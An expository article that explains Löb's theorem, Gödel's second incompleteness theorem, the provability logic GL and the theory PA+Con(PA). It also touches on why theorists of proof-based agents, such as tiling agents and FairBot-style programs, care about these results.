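# Löb's theorem and PA+Con(PA): what a reasoner can prove about its own proofs

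## Background: arithmetic that talks about proofs, and agents that act on them

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a more general result: a consistent theory containing ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" only for sentences it already proves. Most people initially expect such a theory to prove this for every sentence, since someone who accepts a set of axioms presumably accepts whatever follows from them.

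An obvious repair is to add some of the missing trust as a new axiom. The simplest such theory is PA+Con(PA), Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Löb's theorem and PA+Con(PA) belong to pure logic, but artificial intelligence researchers later used them to study agents that act only on what they can prove. All of this relies on one construction from the 1930s, a sentence about numbers that is true exactly when some other sentence has a proof.

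### Peano arithmetic and the coding of proofs

Peano arithmetic, PA for short, is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. "First-order" means that its variables range over numbers and never over sets of numbers. The language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition, multiplication and equality, along with the usual logical vocabulary. A handful of axioms fix how these symbols behave. The rest are instances of induction: for every formula φ(x), PA has the axiom

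φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x).

That makes infinitely many axioms, but a computer can check whether a given formula is one of them. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as the step from A and A → B to B. A computer can therefore check any purported proof, but no program can decide, for every sentence, whether a proof of it exists.

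PA is about numbers, but proofs are strings of symbols. In 1931, Kurt Gödel connected the two by giving every string a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, for example, assigns 1 to the symbol 0 and 5 to the equals sign, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These numbers become the exponents of the first three primes: 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Since every number factors into primes in only one way, the formula can be recovered from its number. A proof is a list of formulas, so encoding the list of their numbers in the same way gives the proof a number too. The details of the scheme hardly matter as long as a machine can translate in both directions.

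Checking a proof now amounts to a calculation, and PA's language can express any calculation. In particular it contains a formula Prf(x, y) that is true when x is the code of a PA proof of the formula with code y. Writing ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral that names the code of φ, one can define

□φ as ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝).

The formula □φ means that some number codes a proof of φ from the axioms of PA. The box is convenient but, as the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warn, slightly misleading. It makes φ look like a part of □φ, which actually contains only a very long numeral for φ.

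### Four things to keep apart

A lot of confusion about Löb's theorem comes from mixing up a sentence, its proof, the claim that it has a proof, and a proof of that claim. Comparing an obvious truth with an obvious falsehood shows the differences most clearly.

| | What it is | If φ is 0 = 0 | If φ is 0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | a sentence about numbers | true | false |
| a proof of φ | a finite list of formulas ending in φ | exists | does not exist, if PA is consistent |
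| □φ | a different sentence about numbers | true | false, if PA is consistent |
| a proof of □φ | a finite list of formulas ending in □φ | exists | does not exist, if every theorem of PA is true |

By construction, □φ is true exactly when a proof of φ exists in PA. PA itself can prove only some of the connections between φ and □φ. Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ. But PA often can't prove the implication φ → □φ, because some truths have no proof in PA, and Löb's theorem restricts when PA can prove the converse, □φ → φ.

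### Consistency, soundness and two kinds of sentence

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. A theory that proves a contradiction proves everything, including ⊥, so PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥, called Con(PA), expresses this.

A theory of arithmetic is sound if every sentence it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers, called the standard model. PA is sound because its axioms are true of these numbers and its rules derive only truths from truths. Doubting this would mean doubting much of ordinary mathematics as well. Soundness implies consistency, since ⊥ is false, but a consistent theory can still prove other falsehoods, as an example below shows.

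Whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence depends on the sentence's logical form. A Σ1 sentence states that some number passes a mechanical check. For example, "this program halts" means that the program has stopped after some number of steps. Every sentence □φ is also Σ1, because it states that some number codes a proof of φ. A Π1 sentence states that every number passes a mechanical check. The irrationality of the square root of 2 can be stated as a Π1 sentence: no positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² = 2y². Con(PA) is also Π1, because it states that no number codes a proof of ⊥. The negation of a Σ1 sentence is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, and vice versa.

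PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. Suppose a program halts after 4,000 steps. The axioms for addition and multiplication are enough to carry out any calculation with particular numbers, so there is a PA proof that writes out the 4,000 steps and confirms that the program has stopped at the end of them. It follows in one more line that there is a number of steps after which the program stops. The same argument works for every true Σ1 sentence, because some particular number makes it true and PA can verify this by calculation.

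The same argument does not work for Π1 sentences. If a Π1 sentence is true, PA can prove each of its instances, but no finite proof contains all of these verifications, and the axioms may not yield a general argument that covers them all. If a Π1 sentence is false, it has a counterexample that PA can verify, so PA refutes the sentence. Any Π1 sentence that PA fails to refute is therefore true, which is how one can recognise certain unprovable sentences as true.

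PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, but it does not follow that every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. This second property, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls 1-consistency, follows from soundness but not from consistency alone.

### What PA can prove about □

Almost everything in the theory of provability follows from three facts about the box. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a clumsier set of conditions in a textbook of 1939, and Löb put them into the form that has become standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states them for PA in this order, though other texts number them differently:

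1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. A proof of φ has a code number, so □φ is a true Σ1 sentence, and PA proves all of those.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, write one after the other and add ψ as a last line.
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ. The reasoning behind condition 1 is itself elementary enough for PA to carry out.

The reason given for condition 3 is short because it leaves out the work of turning the argument for condition 1 into a proof inside PA. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that this takes about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering. The same work shows that PA proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ, and condition 3 is the special case where σ is □φ.

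Conditions 1 and 3 are easy to confuse. Condition 1 is a rule that takes a proof of φ and yields a proof of □φ, while condition 3 is a single implication that PA proves whether or not φ has a proof. Neither is the implication φ → □φ, which would mean that every truth is provable.

The three conditions also do not uniquely define provability. The formula that expresses "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies all of them, and proving this is an exercise in the same lecture notes. The conditions are useful because the proofs of the main theorems need little else besides a way of building sentences that refer to themselves.

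### Self-reference and Gödel's second theorem

The diagonal lemma supplies it. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Loosely, D asserts of itself that it has the property A. The construction is not viciously circular, and the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* first carry it out in English. The diagonalization of a predicate is the sentence formed by applying the predicate to its own quotation, as in "is English" is English. Diagonalizing the predicate "has a diagonalization that is not provable" gives a sentence about the diagonalization of that predicate, which is the sentence itself, so it asserts its own unprovability. In arithmetic, code numbers replace quotation marks, and substituting a numeral into a formula replaces applying a predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization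 Lemma* gives the full proof in about a page.

The lemma shows only that PA proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). The two sides are different strings with different codes, and "says of itself" is a figure of speech for their provable equivalence. This equivalence is enough for the later arguments.

Applying the lemma to "x is not provable" gives Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by condition 1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent PA therefore does not prove G. PA can carry out this argument itself, using the three conditions, and so it proves Con(PA) → G. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same holds for every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a machine can recognise,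 including PA+Con(PA), which cannot prove its own consistency. Popescu and Traytel developed both of Gödel's theorems in the proof-checking system Isabelle/HOL in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*.

The theorem shows that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), though stronger theories, such as standard set theory, can. This is not a reason to doubt PA, although people often take it as one. A PA proof of Con(PA) would not have been reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

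The formula used to express provability also matters. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser introduced a variant in which φ counts as provable if some number codes a proof of it and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. If PA is consistent, this variant is true of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet PA proves the "consistency" statement built from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Rosser's version does not satisfy all three conditions, so the proof of the second theorem does not work for it. The limits described here therefore apply to the ordinary way of expressing provability, and one can formally avoid them by choosing a less natural one.

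### Proofs of infinite length

If PA does not prove Con(PA), then adding its negation, □⊥, to PA's axioms gives a consistent theory, PA+¬Con(PA). This theory is unsound, because it proves the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

Every consistent first-order theory has a model, meaning a structure in which all its axioms hold. Since PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent, some structure satisfies every axiom of PA and also contains an object that passes the test for coding a proof of ⊥. That object cannot be an ordinary number, because PA can prove of each ordinary number that it codes no such proof. Logicians call such a structure a nonstandard model. It contains the ordinary numbers followed by extra elements, each larger than every ordinary number, and it still satisfies induction and all the other axioms of PA.

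Inside the model, the extra element looks like the code of a valid proof. Seen from outside, the "proof" has infinitely many symbols, so it is not a real proof, which must be finite. PA's axioms cannot exclude such infinite proofs because they do not fully capture what "finite" means. In such a model □⊥ is true and ⊥ is false, so □⊥ → ⊥ fails there and cannot be a theorem of PA, since PA's theorems hold in all its models. This helps explain why PA does not prove □φ → φ for every φ, because □φ alone does not guarantee a proof that somebody could write down.

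### An agent that acts on proofs

Suppose a machine has to choose among several actions to achieve a goal G. We give it a description of itself and its surroundings in the language of arithmetic, which is possible whenever the surroundings behave like a computer program. The simplest proof-based agent lists PA proofs one after another and does an action *a* as soon as it finds a proof of "if I do *a*, then G". This agent is an idealisation, with unlimited time to search and no uncertainty about its surroundings, but it is attractive because we can prove theorems about it.

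As long as the world contains only things that don't search for proofs, such as tanks and valves, the agent can prove facts about them and act on those facts without thinking about provability. Problems arise when its world contains a prover. This might be a successor that the agent could build, its own later self, or another program in a game that is searching for proofs about the agent at the same moment. Patrick LaVictoire, who wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on the theory of such agents, gave this as the reason for the field's interest in a theorem from 1955. In the passage that MIRI's *New report* quotes, he explains that the theorem shows the basic form of the self-reference that arises once a program has to count its own output among the facts about its world.

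One of the agent's options is to switch on a successor, a machine B that has the same goal and follows the same rule. The agent can read B's program, so it can prove that B does *b* only if B has found a PA proof that *b* achieves the goal. In symbols, B's doing *b* implies □(*b* → G). The agent needs to show that B's doing *b* leads to G, which requires inferring *b* → G from □(*b* → G).

The agent has to decide whether to switch B on before B has proved anything, perhaps because B will be faster or will know things that the agent does not yet know. It cannot check B's future proofs line by line, so it must trust them in advance. The *tiling agents* entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this work appeared, defines such trust between agents with the same axioms as a formal proof that whatever the later agent concludes will be true. For a single action *b*, this proof would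 have to establish □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G), an implication of the form that Löb's theorem restricts.

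## Löb's theorem and its proof

### Henkin's question

Implications of the form □φ → φ first drew attention through a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and a proof of G would make PA inconsistent. Henkin considered the opposite case, a sentence H that asserts its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. He asked whether PA proves H.

Gödel's argument does not settle whether PA proves H. If PA proves H, it proves □H both by condition 1 and from the equivalence, so no contradiction arises. If PA does not prove H, then □H and H are both false, which is not contradictory either. But PA cannot refute H. If it did, it would prove ¬□H and therefore its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, and Gödel's second theorem rules that out. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, suspect that Henkin had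 noticed that PA cannot refute H, because he asked only whether the sentence is provable or independent.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He counted a formula as expressing provability if PA proves it of exactly the codes of PA's theorems. Henkin found a simple example. It uses the formula "x is provable, or x = t", where t names the sentence that results from putting t in for x. That sentence is provable because t = t. The formula "x is provable, and x ≠ t", with t chosen in the same way, gives a sentence that PA refutes. Yet both formulas are true of exactly the provable sentences.

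Henkin rejected both as answers to his question. In a review of Kreisel's paper, he objected that "provable or equal to t" is a different proposition from "provable", even if the two are true of the same sentences, and he asked again about the ordinary formula. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) showed that PA proves H for that formula. Löb's first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and he credits the more general theorem to a suggestion by the journal's referee. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

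### What the theorem states

Löb's theorem is a rule about what PA proves:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves every implication with φ as its conclusion. So PA proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. This answers Henkin's question, because PA proves H ↔ □H, which implies □H → H, and so PA proves H.

The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem is a true statement about finite colourings that PA can express but cannot prove. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore cannot prove the implication "if PA proves the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, then that theorem is true" either, although the implication is true and looks much weaker than the theorem itself. The same is true of Gödel's G, where one can check it by hand. Since G is equivalent to ¬□G, the implication □G → G is equivalent to □G → ¬□G, which simplifies to ¬□G and is therefore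 equivalent to G.

The rule also lets us show that PA proves φ by taking □φ as an extra premise and deriving φ from it. A later section discusses programs that depend on this method, such as FairBot, which cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

PA can also prove a version of the theorem about itself. For every φ, PA proves the single sentence

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

This formalized version boxes both the hypothesis and the conclusion. Most mistakes about Löb's theorem come from dropping one of the boxes.

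### Löb's proof

Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Every line below is a theorem of PA.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | condition 1, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | condition 2, applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | condition 2 again |
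| 6 | □L → □□L | condition 3 |
| 7 | □L → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the hypothesis |
| 9 | □L → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | condition 1, applied to line 10 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ, because the hypothesis is first used at line 8. By line 7, PA has proved that if L is provable, then φ is provable. The hypothesis lets us replace "φ is provable" with φ, which gives line 9. L is equivalent to the implication on line 9, so PA proves L.

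The proof as a whole can seem mysterious, even though each line is easy to check. It is easier to follow when compared with Curry's paradox, which Löb derived in ordinary language by the same method at the end of his paper. The paradox uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A can be any claim. In the Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem*, part of a free logic textbook, A is "Santa Claus exists", and the argument is almost parallel to the proof.

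| In English, with X = "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists" | In PA, with L ↔ (□L → φ) |
|---|---|
| Suppose X is true. | Suppose □L. |
| Then X holds: if X is true, Santa Claus exists. | Then □(□L → φ), by line 4. |
| X is true, by supposition. | Also □□L, by line 6. |
| So Santa Claus exists. | So □φ, by line 7. Getting from there to φ takes line 8. |
| We have shown that if X is true, Santa Claus exists. That is X, so X is true. | We have shown □L → φ. That is equivalent to L, so PA proves L, and therefore □L. |
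| So Santa Claus exists. | So φ. |

The columns differ in the fourth row. In English we may pass from "it is true that Santa Claus exists" to "Santa Claus exists", so the argument proves anything. In PA the same reasoning takes place inside the box and ends at □φ. Deriving φ from □φ requires □φ → φ, which PA proves only for some sentences φ. PA avoids the paradox because it does not prove this implication for every φ. If it did, the argument in the right-hand column would prove every φ, including ⊥, and Curry's paradox would be an actual inconsistency in arithmetic.

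PA cannot carry out the English argument directly, with truth in place of provability, because it cannot express X. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences, so PA has no formula for "is true".

Halbach and Visser prove the formalized version by applying Löb's rule to it, without repeating the twelve-line proof. Let M be the sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ. By Löb's rule, it is enough for PA to prove □M → M, so assume □M and □(□φ → φ) and derive □φ. Condition 3 turns the second assumption into □□(□φ → φ), which together with □M gives □□φ by condition 2. Condition 2 also turns □(□φ → φ) into □□φ → □φ, so □φ follows. PA therefore proves □M → M, and by Löb's rule it proves M.

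### From Gödel's theorem and back

A shorter proof replaces the sentence L with Gödel's second theorem, whose proof already contains the self-reference. Suppose again that PA proves □φ → φ, and consider the theory PA+¬φ.

1. PA+¬φ proves ¬□φ, because it has ¬φ as an axiom and □φ would imply φ.
2. PA fails to prove φ exactly when PA+¬φ is consistent. This is ordinary proof by contradiction, and PA can verify it. So ¬□φ is equivalent, in PA, to Con(PA+¬φ).
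3. PA+¬φ therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
5. Since adding ¬φ to PA produces a contradiction, PA proves φ.

The version of the proof in Sevilla Molina's *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* skips step 2 and goes from step 1 straight to the inconsistency. But step 2 is needed to connect the sentence ¬□φ, which is about proofs from the axioms of PA, with Gödel's theorem for PA+¬φ, which is about proofs from a larger set of axioms.

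The same argument, read in the other direction, shows how □φ → φ fails. Let φ be any sentence that PA does not prove. Then PA+¬φ is consistent, so it does not prove ¬□φ, and some model of PA makes φ false and □φ true. This model is nonstandard, like the one described earlier for ⊥.

Nobody is sure who found this proof. In *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, Kadvany (2012) says the logician George Boolos credited a conversation with Saul Kripke, who was "perhaps the first" to notice it. Smorynski (2012), replying on the same mailing list, says he rediscovered the proof at a conference around 1974. He says Dana Scott told him that Kreisel had found it decades before, but when he wrote to Kreisel, Kreisel denied ever having seen it. The earliest discovery Smorynski knows of is Kripke's, in 1967.

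Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The instance of PA's soundness schema for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing ¬□⊥, or Con(PA). By Löb's theorem, if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA).

### A proof that 2 = 1

Löb's theorem cannot be simplified to "if □φ → φ, then φ", or in symbols (□φ → φ) → φ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, based a puzzle on this mistaken simplification in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, a post that presents Löb's proof as a ten-step comic strip.

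The puzzle starts from the deduction theorem, which says that if adding A to a theory's axioms makes B provable, then the theory without A proves A → B. Löb's theorem lets us prove C whenever we have □C → C. So, supposedly, PA proves (□C → C) → C for every C. Now suppose that C has no proof. Then □C is false, so □C → C is true, because an implication with a false premise is true, and C follows. Every unprovable sentence would then be true, including 2 = 1, which has no proof.

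The error is in applying the deduction theorem, which requires a proof of C in PA + (□C → C), the theory that adds □C → C to PA as an axiom. Löb's theorem instead assumes that PA proves □C → C from its own axioms.

Many commenters on the post got this far. Yudkowsky also asked which step breaks if one reruns Löb's proof with □C → C as an assumption. In the table above, lines 1 to 7 still hold because they are theorems of PA. Line 8 is now the assumption, and lines 9 and 10 follow from it. Line 11 fails because it applies condition 1 to L, which requires a proof of L in PA, and we have proved L only in PA + (□C → C). In the cartoon's numbering, this is step 8, which puts a box around □L → C. A commenter who tried the steps one by one got stuck there.

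Reinterpreting the box as provability in the enlarged theory PA + (□C → C) doesn't fix the argument. Condition 1 then works at line 11, but line 8 is no longer justified. Line 8 would now mean that C is true if the *enlarged* theory proves it, and the added axiom covers only proofs from PA.

When C = ⊥, the enlarged theory is PA+Con(PA), because □⊥ → ⊥ is Con(PA). This theory is sound, so it has no proof of ⊥ to which the deduction theorem could be applied. The formula (□C → C) → C is also equivalent, by propositional logic, to "C is provable or C is true", which is false when C is 2 = 1 because 2 = 1 is neither provable nor true.

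The number and position of the boxes decide everything:

| Formula | Status |
|---|---|
| □(□C → C) → □C | PA proves it for every C |
| □(□C → C) → C | true for every C, because PA is sound, but PA proves it only when PA proves C |
| (□C → C) → C | false when C is false |
| (□C → C) → □C | false when C is false, and also when C is true but unprovable |

Modal logic, the study of operators such as "necessarily", has the same restriction. Its rule for inferring □A from A applies only when A has been derived without assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The restriction matters only for operators that lack A → □A. Computer scientists use an operator ▶, pronounced "later", to reason about programs that refer to their own output at a later step, and nLab's *Löb's theorem* lists (▶P → P) → P as a valid principle for it. P → ▶P typically holds for this operator, so one may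 infer ▶P from P even under an assumption, which is the step that fails for provability.

### GL, the logic of the box

Löb's proof used nothing about numbers after the first line. That suggests leaving the numbers out and studying □ as a modal operator in its own right. The resulting system is GL, short for Gödel-Löb logic. Its formulas are built from ⊥, the usual connectives, □, and letters p, q and so on that can stand for any sentences of arithmetic. Its axioms are

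- all propositional tautologies,
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A,

and its rules are modus ponens (from A and A → B infer B) and necessitation (if A is a theorem, so is □A). These are conditions 1 and 2 together with the formalized Löb theorem. Condition 3 is missing because, as Dick de Jongh discovered, it follows from the others. Given □A, one can show □(□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)). Löb's axiom turns this into □(A ∧ □A), which contains □□A.

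According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Löb's axiom first appeared in print as a modal principle in 1963, in a paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics. The paper did not consider arithmetic.

If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence obtained by substituting arithmetical sentences for the formula's letters. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976. If GL fails to prove A, then some finite diagram of "worlds" (explained below) makes A false, and Solovay showed how to build arithmetical sentences that imitate the diagram closely enough that PA does not prove the corresponding instance of A. He built them with self-referential constructions, as did everyone after him until *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) gave a proof that avoids them.

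A program can decide whether GL proves a given formula, using memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, although no program can do the same for PA. A program can therefore answer any question about provability in PA that can be written using only boxes and connectives.

GL describes what PA can *prove* about provability, and Solovay found a companion system, S, that describes what is *true* about it. S adds □A → A for every A to the theorems of GL. It must drop necessitation, because otherwise □A → A would yield □(□A → A), Löb's axiom would yield □A, and A would follow for every A.

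Computers have checked all of this. In *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022), Maggesi and Perini Brogi verified that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold in all the relevant finite diagrams. That result does not involve arithmetic. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), Saitou and Noguchi covered the arithmetical side in the proof checker Lean 4. They derived Löb's theorem and its formalized version from the three conditions, and showed that the ordinary provability formula satisfies these conditions for PA and even for a much weaker theory with induction only for Σ1 formulas. They then formalized Solovay's theorem in April 2025 and know of no earlier machine-checked proof.

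The main difficulty was arithmetization, which means defining formulas and proofs inside arithmetic and proving their basic properties there. Writing out the required proofs would have meant working in what Saitou and Noguchi describe as "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system". They avoided this by reasoning about an arbitrary model of the theory, since a theory proves every sentence that holds in all its models.

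### Evaluating formulas on a chain

The diagrams used for these results consist of finitely many worlds, some of which "see" others. Every formula is either true or false at each world. Connectives work as usual within a world, and □A is true at a world when A is true at every world it sees. For GL, no world may see itself, and if one world sees a second and the second sees a third, the first must also see the third.

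Saitou and Noguchi also verified that GL proves a formula without letters if and only if the formula holds on every finite chain, the simplest kind of diagram. The worlds in a chain are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each world sees all the worlds with smaller numbers. Then □A is true at world n when A is true at all of 0, …, n−1. World 0 sees nothing, so every formula that begins with a box is true there, even □⊥.

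| Formula | Meaning | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | a contradiction | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ | PA is inconsistent | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | PA proves that PA is inconsistent | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent | false | true | true | true |

PA proves a formula if and only if the formula's row is true at every world. The formula is true of the ordinary numbers if and only if its row is true from some world onwards. Every row eventually becomes constant, because a formula contains only finitely many boxes. The row for ¬□⊥ is false at world 0 and true from then on, so Con(PA) is true and PA does not prove it. Gödel needed much more work to show this, and here that work is contained in the proof that the chains give correct answers.

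We can add a row for □¬□⊥, "PA proves that PA is consistent". Like every formula of the form □A, it is true at world 0. It is false at every later world, because each of them sees world 0, where ¬□⊥ is false. This row matches the row for □⊥ at every world, so PA proves that the two formulas are equivalent. In other words, PA proves that it proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent.

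Löb's axiom is easy to explain on a chain. Suppose □A is false at world n. Then A is false somewhere below n, and there is a lowest world where it is false. A holds everywhere below that world, so □A is true there but A is false, which makes □A → A false. Since that world is below n, □(□A → A) is false at n. Hence □A is true wherever □(□A → A) is true. This is ordinary mathematical induction. If A holds at each world provided that it holds at all lower worlds, then A holds everywhere.

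Some formulas with letters fail only on diagrams that branch. For instance, □(□p → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p) is true on every chain, but GL does not prove it, because it can fail at a world that sees two others, neither of which sees the other.

### Removing the self-reference

Gödel's G, Henkin's H and Löb's L each solve an equation in which the sentence itself appears on both sides. GL provides a general method for solving such equations. Let A(p) be a formula in which every occurrence of p lies inside a box. By the fixed-point theorem, which de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in the 1970s, there is a formula B, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Any two solutions are provably equivalent in GL.

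On a chain, we can compute the solution one world at a time. Gödel's equation is p ↔ ¬□p. At world 0, □p is true, so p is false. Every later world sees world 0, so □p is false and p is true at each of them. These are also the values of ¬□⊥, so G is equivalent to Con(PA), and all sentences that assert their own unprovability in PA are equivalent to one another. Henkin's equation is p ↔ □p. Its solution is true at world 0, hence at world 1, and so on up the chain, so H is equivalent to 0 = 0.

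The computation works because p occurs only inside boxes, so its value at each world depends only on worlds already dealt with. Without this requirement the theorem fails, because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and p ↔ p has more than one.

The sentence p used in Löb's proof satisfies p ↔ (□p → φ). Up to provable equivalence, p is □φ → φ, which is the hypothesis of the theorem. Substituting □φ → φ for p on the right-hand side gives □(□φ → φ) → φ. By Löb's axiom and its trivial converse, □(□φ → φ) is equivalent to □φ, so the right-hand side reduces to □φ → φ.

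## What PA+Con(PA) proves and what it does not

PA does not prove Con(PA), but Con(PA) is true, so we can add it to PA as an axiom, the sentence ¬□⊥. By Gödel's second theorem, the resulting theory, PA+Con(PA), does not prove its own consistency either, so we can add Con(PA+Con(PA)) as another axiom. Repeating this step gives a sequence of theories, where PA+1 is PA+Con(PA) and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom Con(PA+n).

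All of these theories are sound. PA's axioms are true, so PA is consistent and Con(PA) is true. Every axiom of PA+1 is therefore true, so PA+1 is consistent and the new axiom of PA+2 is true, and so on. Each theory is strictly stronger than the one before it, because it proves a consistency statement that its predecessor does not.

We can write Con(PA+1) with boxes that refer only to PA. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA derives ⊥ from the premise ¬□⊥. By proof by contradiction, this happens exactly when PA proves □⊥. The claim that PA proves □⊥ is written □□⊥, so Con(PA+1) is ¬□□⊥. PA can verify each of these steps, and the same reasoning adds one more box at each later stage. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), a paper about programs that read each other's source code, defines the sequence this way.

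| Theory | Strongest added axiom | Worlds of the chain where that axiom is true | Its own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | none | all | ¬□⊥ |
| PA+1 | ¬□⊥ | 1, 2, 3, … | ¬□□⊥ |
| PA+2 | ¬□□⊥ | 2, 3, 4, … | ¬□□□⊥ |

The table lists only the strongest added axiom because it implies the others. PA proves □⊥ → □□⊥ by condition 3, so ¬□□⊥ implies ¬□⊥.

The chain of worlds from the previous section lets us work out what each theory proves about provability. PA+n proves a formula built only from ⊥, connectives and boxes exactly when the formula is true at world n and at every later world. If such a formula is true of the ordinary numbers, it is true from some world onwards, so some PA+n proves it. For every such formula, some theory in the sequence therefore proves either it or its negation.

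### What the new axiom adds

PA proves Con(PA) → G, so PA+Con(PA) proves Gödel's sentence G in one more step. Adding G to PA would give the same theory, because G and Con(PA) are equivalent in PA. Franzén writes in *Transfinite Progressions* (2014) that the idea of adding such sentences repeatedly arose naturally when Gödel's theorem first appeared.

PA+Con(PA) proves that PA's Π1 theorems are true. Suppose PA proves a false Π1 sentence π. Then π has a counterexample, which PA can verify, so PA also proves ¬π and is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true.

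PA can carry out this argument. For a Π1 sentence π, ¬π is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, and PA proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ, so PA proves ¬π → □¬π. From □π and □¬π, PA derives □⊥. PA therefore proves Con(PA) → (□π → π), and PA+1 proves □π → π for every Π1 sentence π, including those that neither theory proves or refutes. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □π → π only when it proves π.

The converse also holds. The sentence 0 = 1, written ⊥, is trivially Π1, and trusting PA about it means accepting □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(PA). So assuming that PA is consistent is equivalent to assuming that its Π1 theorems are true. This equivalence is why David Hilbert cared so much about consistency proofs in the 1920s, since he regarded Π1 statements as the meaningful core of mathematics. Freund (2020) explains in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* that an elementary consistency proof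 for an abstract theory would have given an elementary proof of each of the theory's Π1 theorems.

The new axiom also lets us prove that certain proofs do not exist. PA never proves ¬□φ for any φ. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so ¬□φ implies Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. PA+1 proves ¬□φ whenever PA refutes φ, since a proof of φ would then make PA inconsistent. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program that always defects. PA proves that the program defects, but it takes PA+1 to prove that PA has no proof that the program cooperates. Their program PrudentBot relies on this difference.

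PA+Con(PA) proves that PA does not prove Con(PA), without the usual condition "if PA is consistent". But it does not prove that PA does not *refute* Con(PA), because that statement, ¬□□⊥, expresses the consistency of PA+Con(PA) itself.

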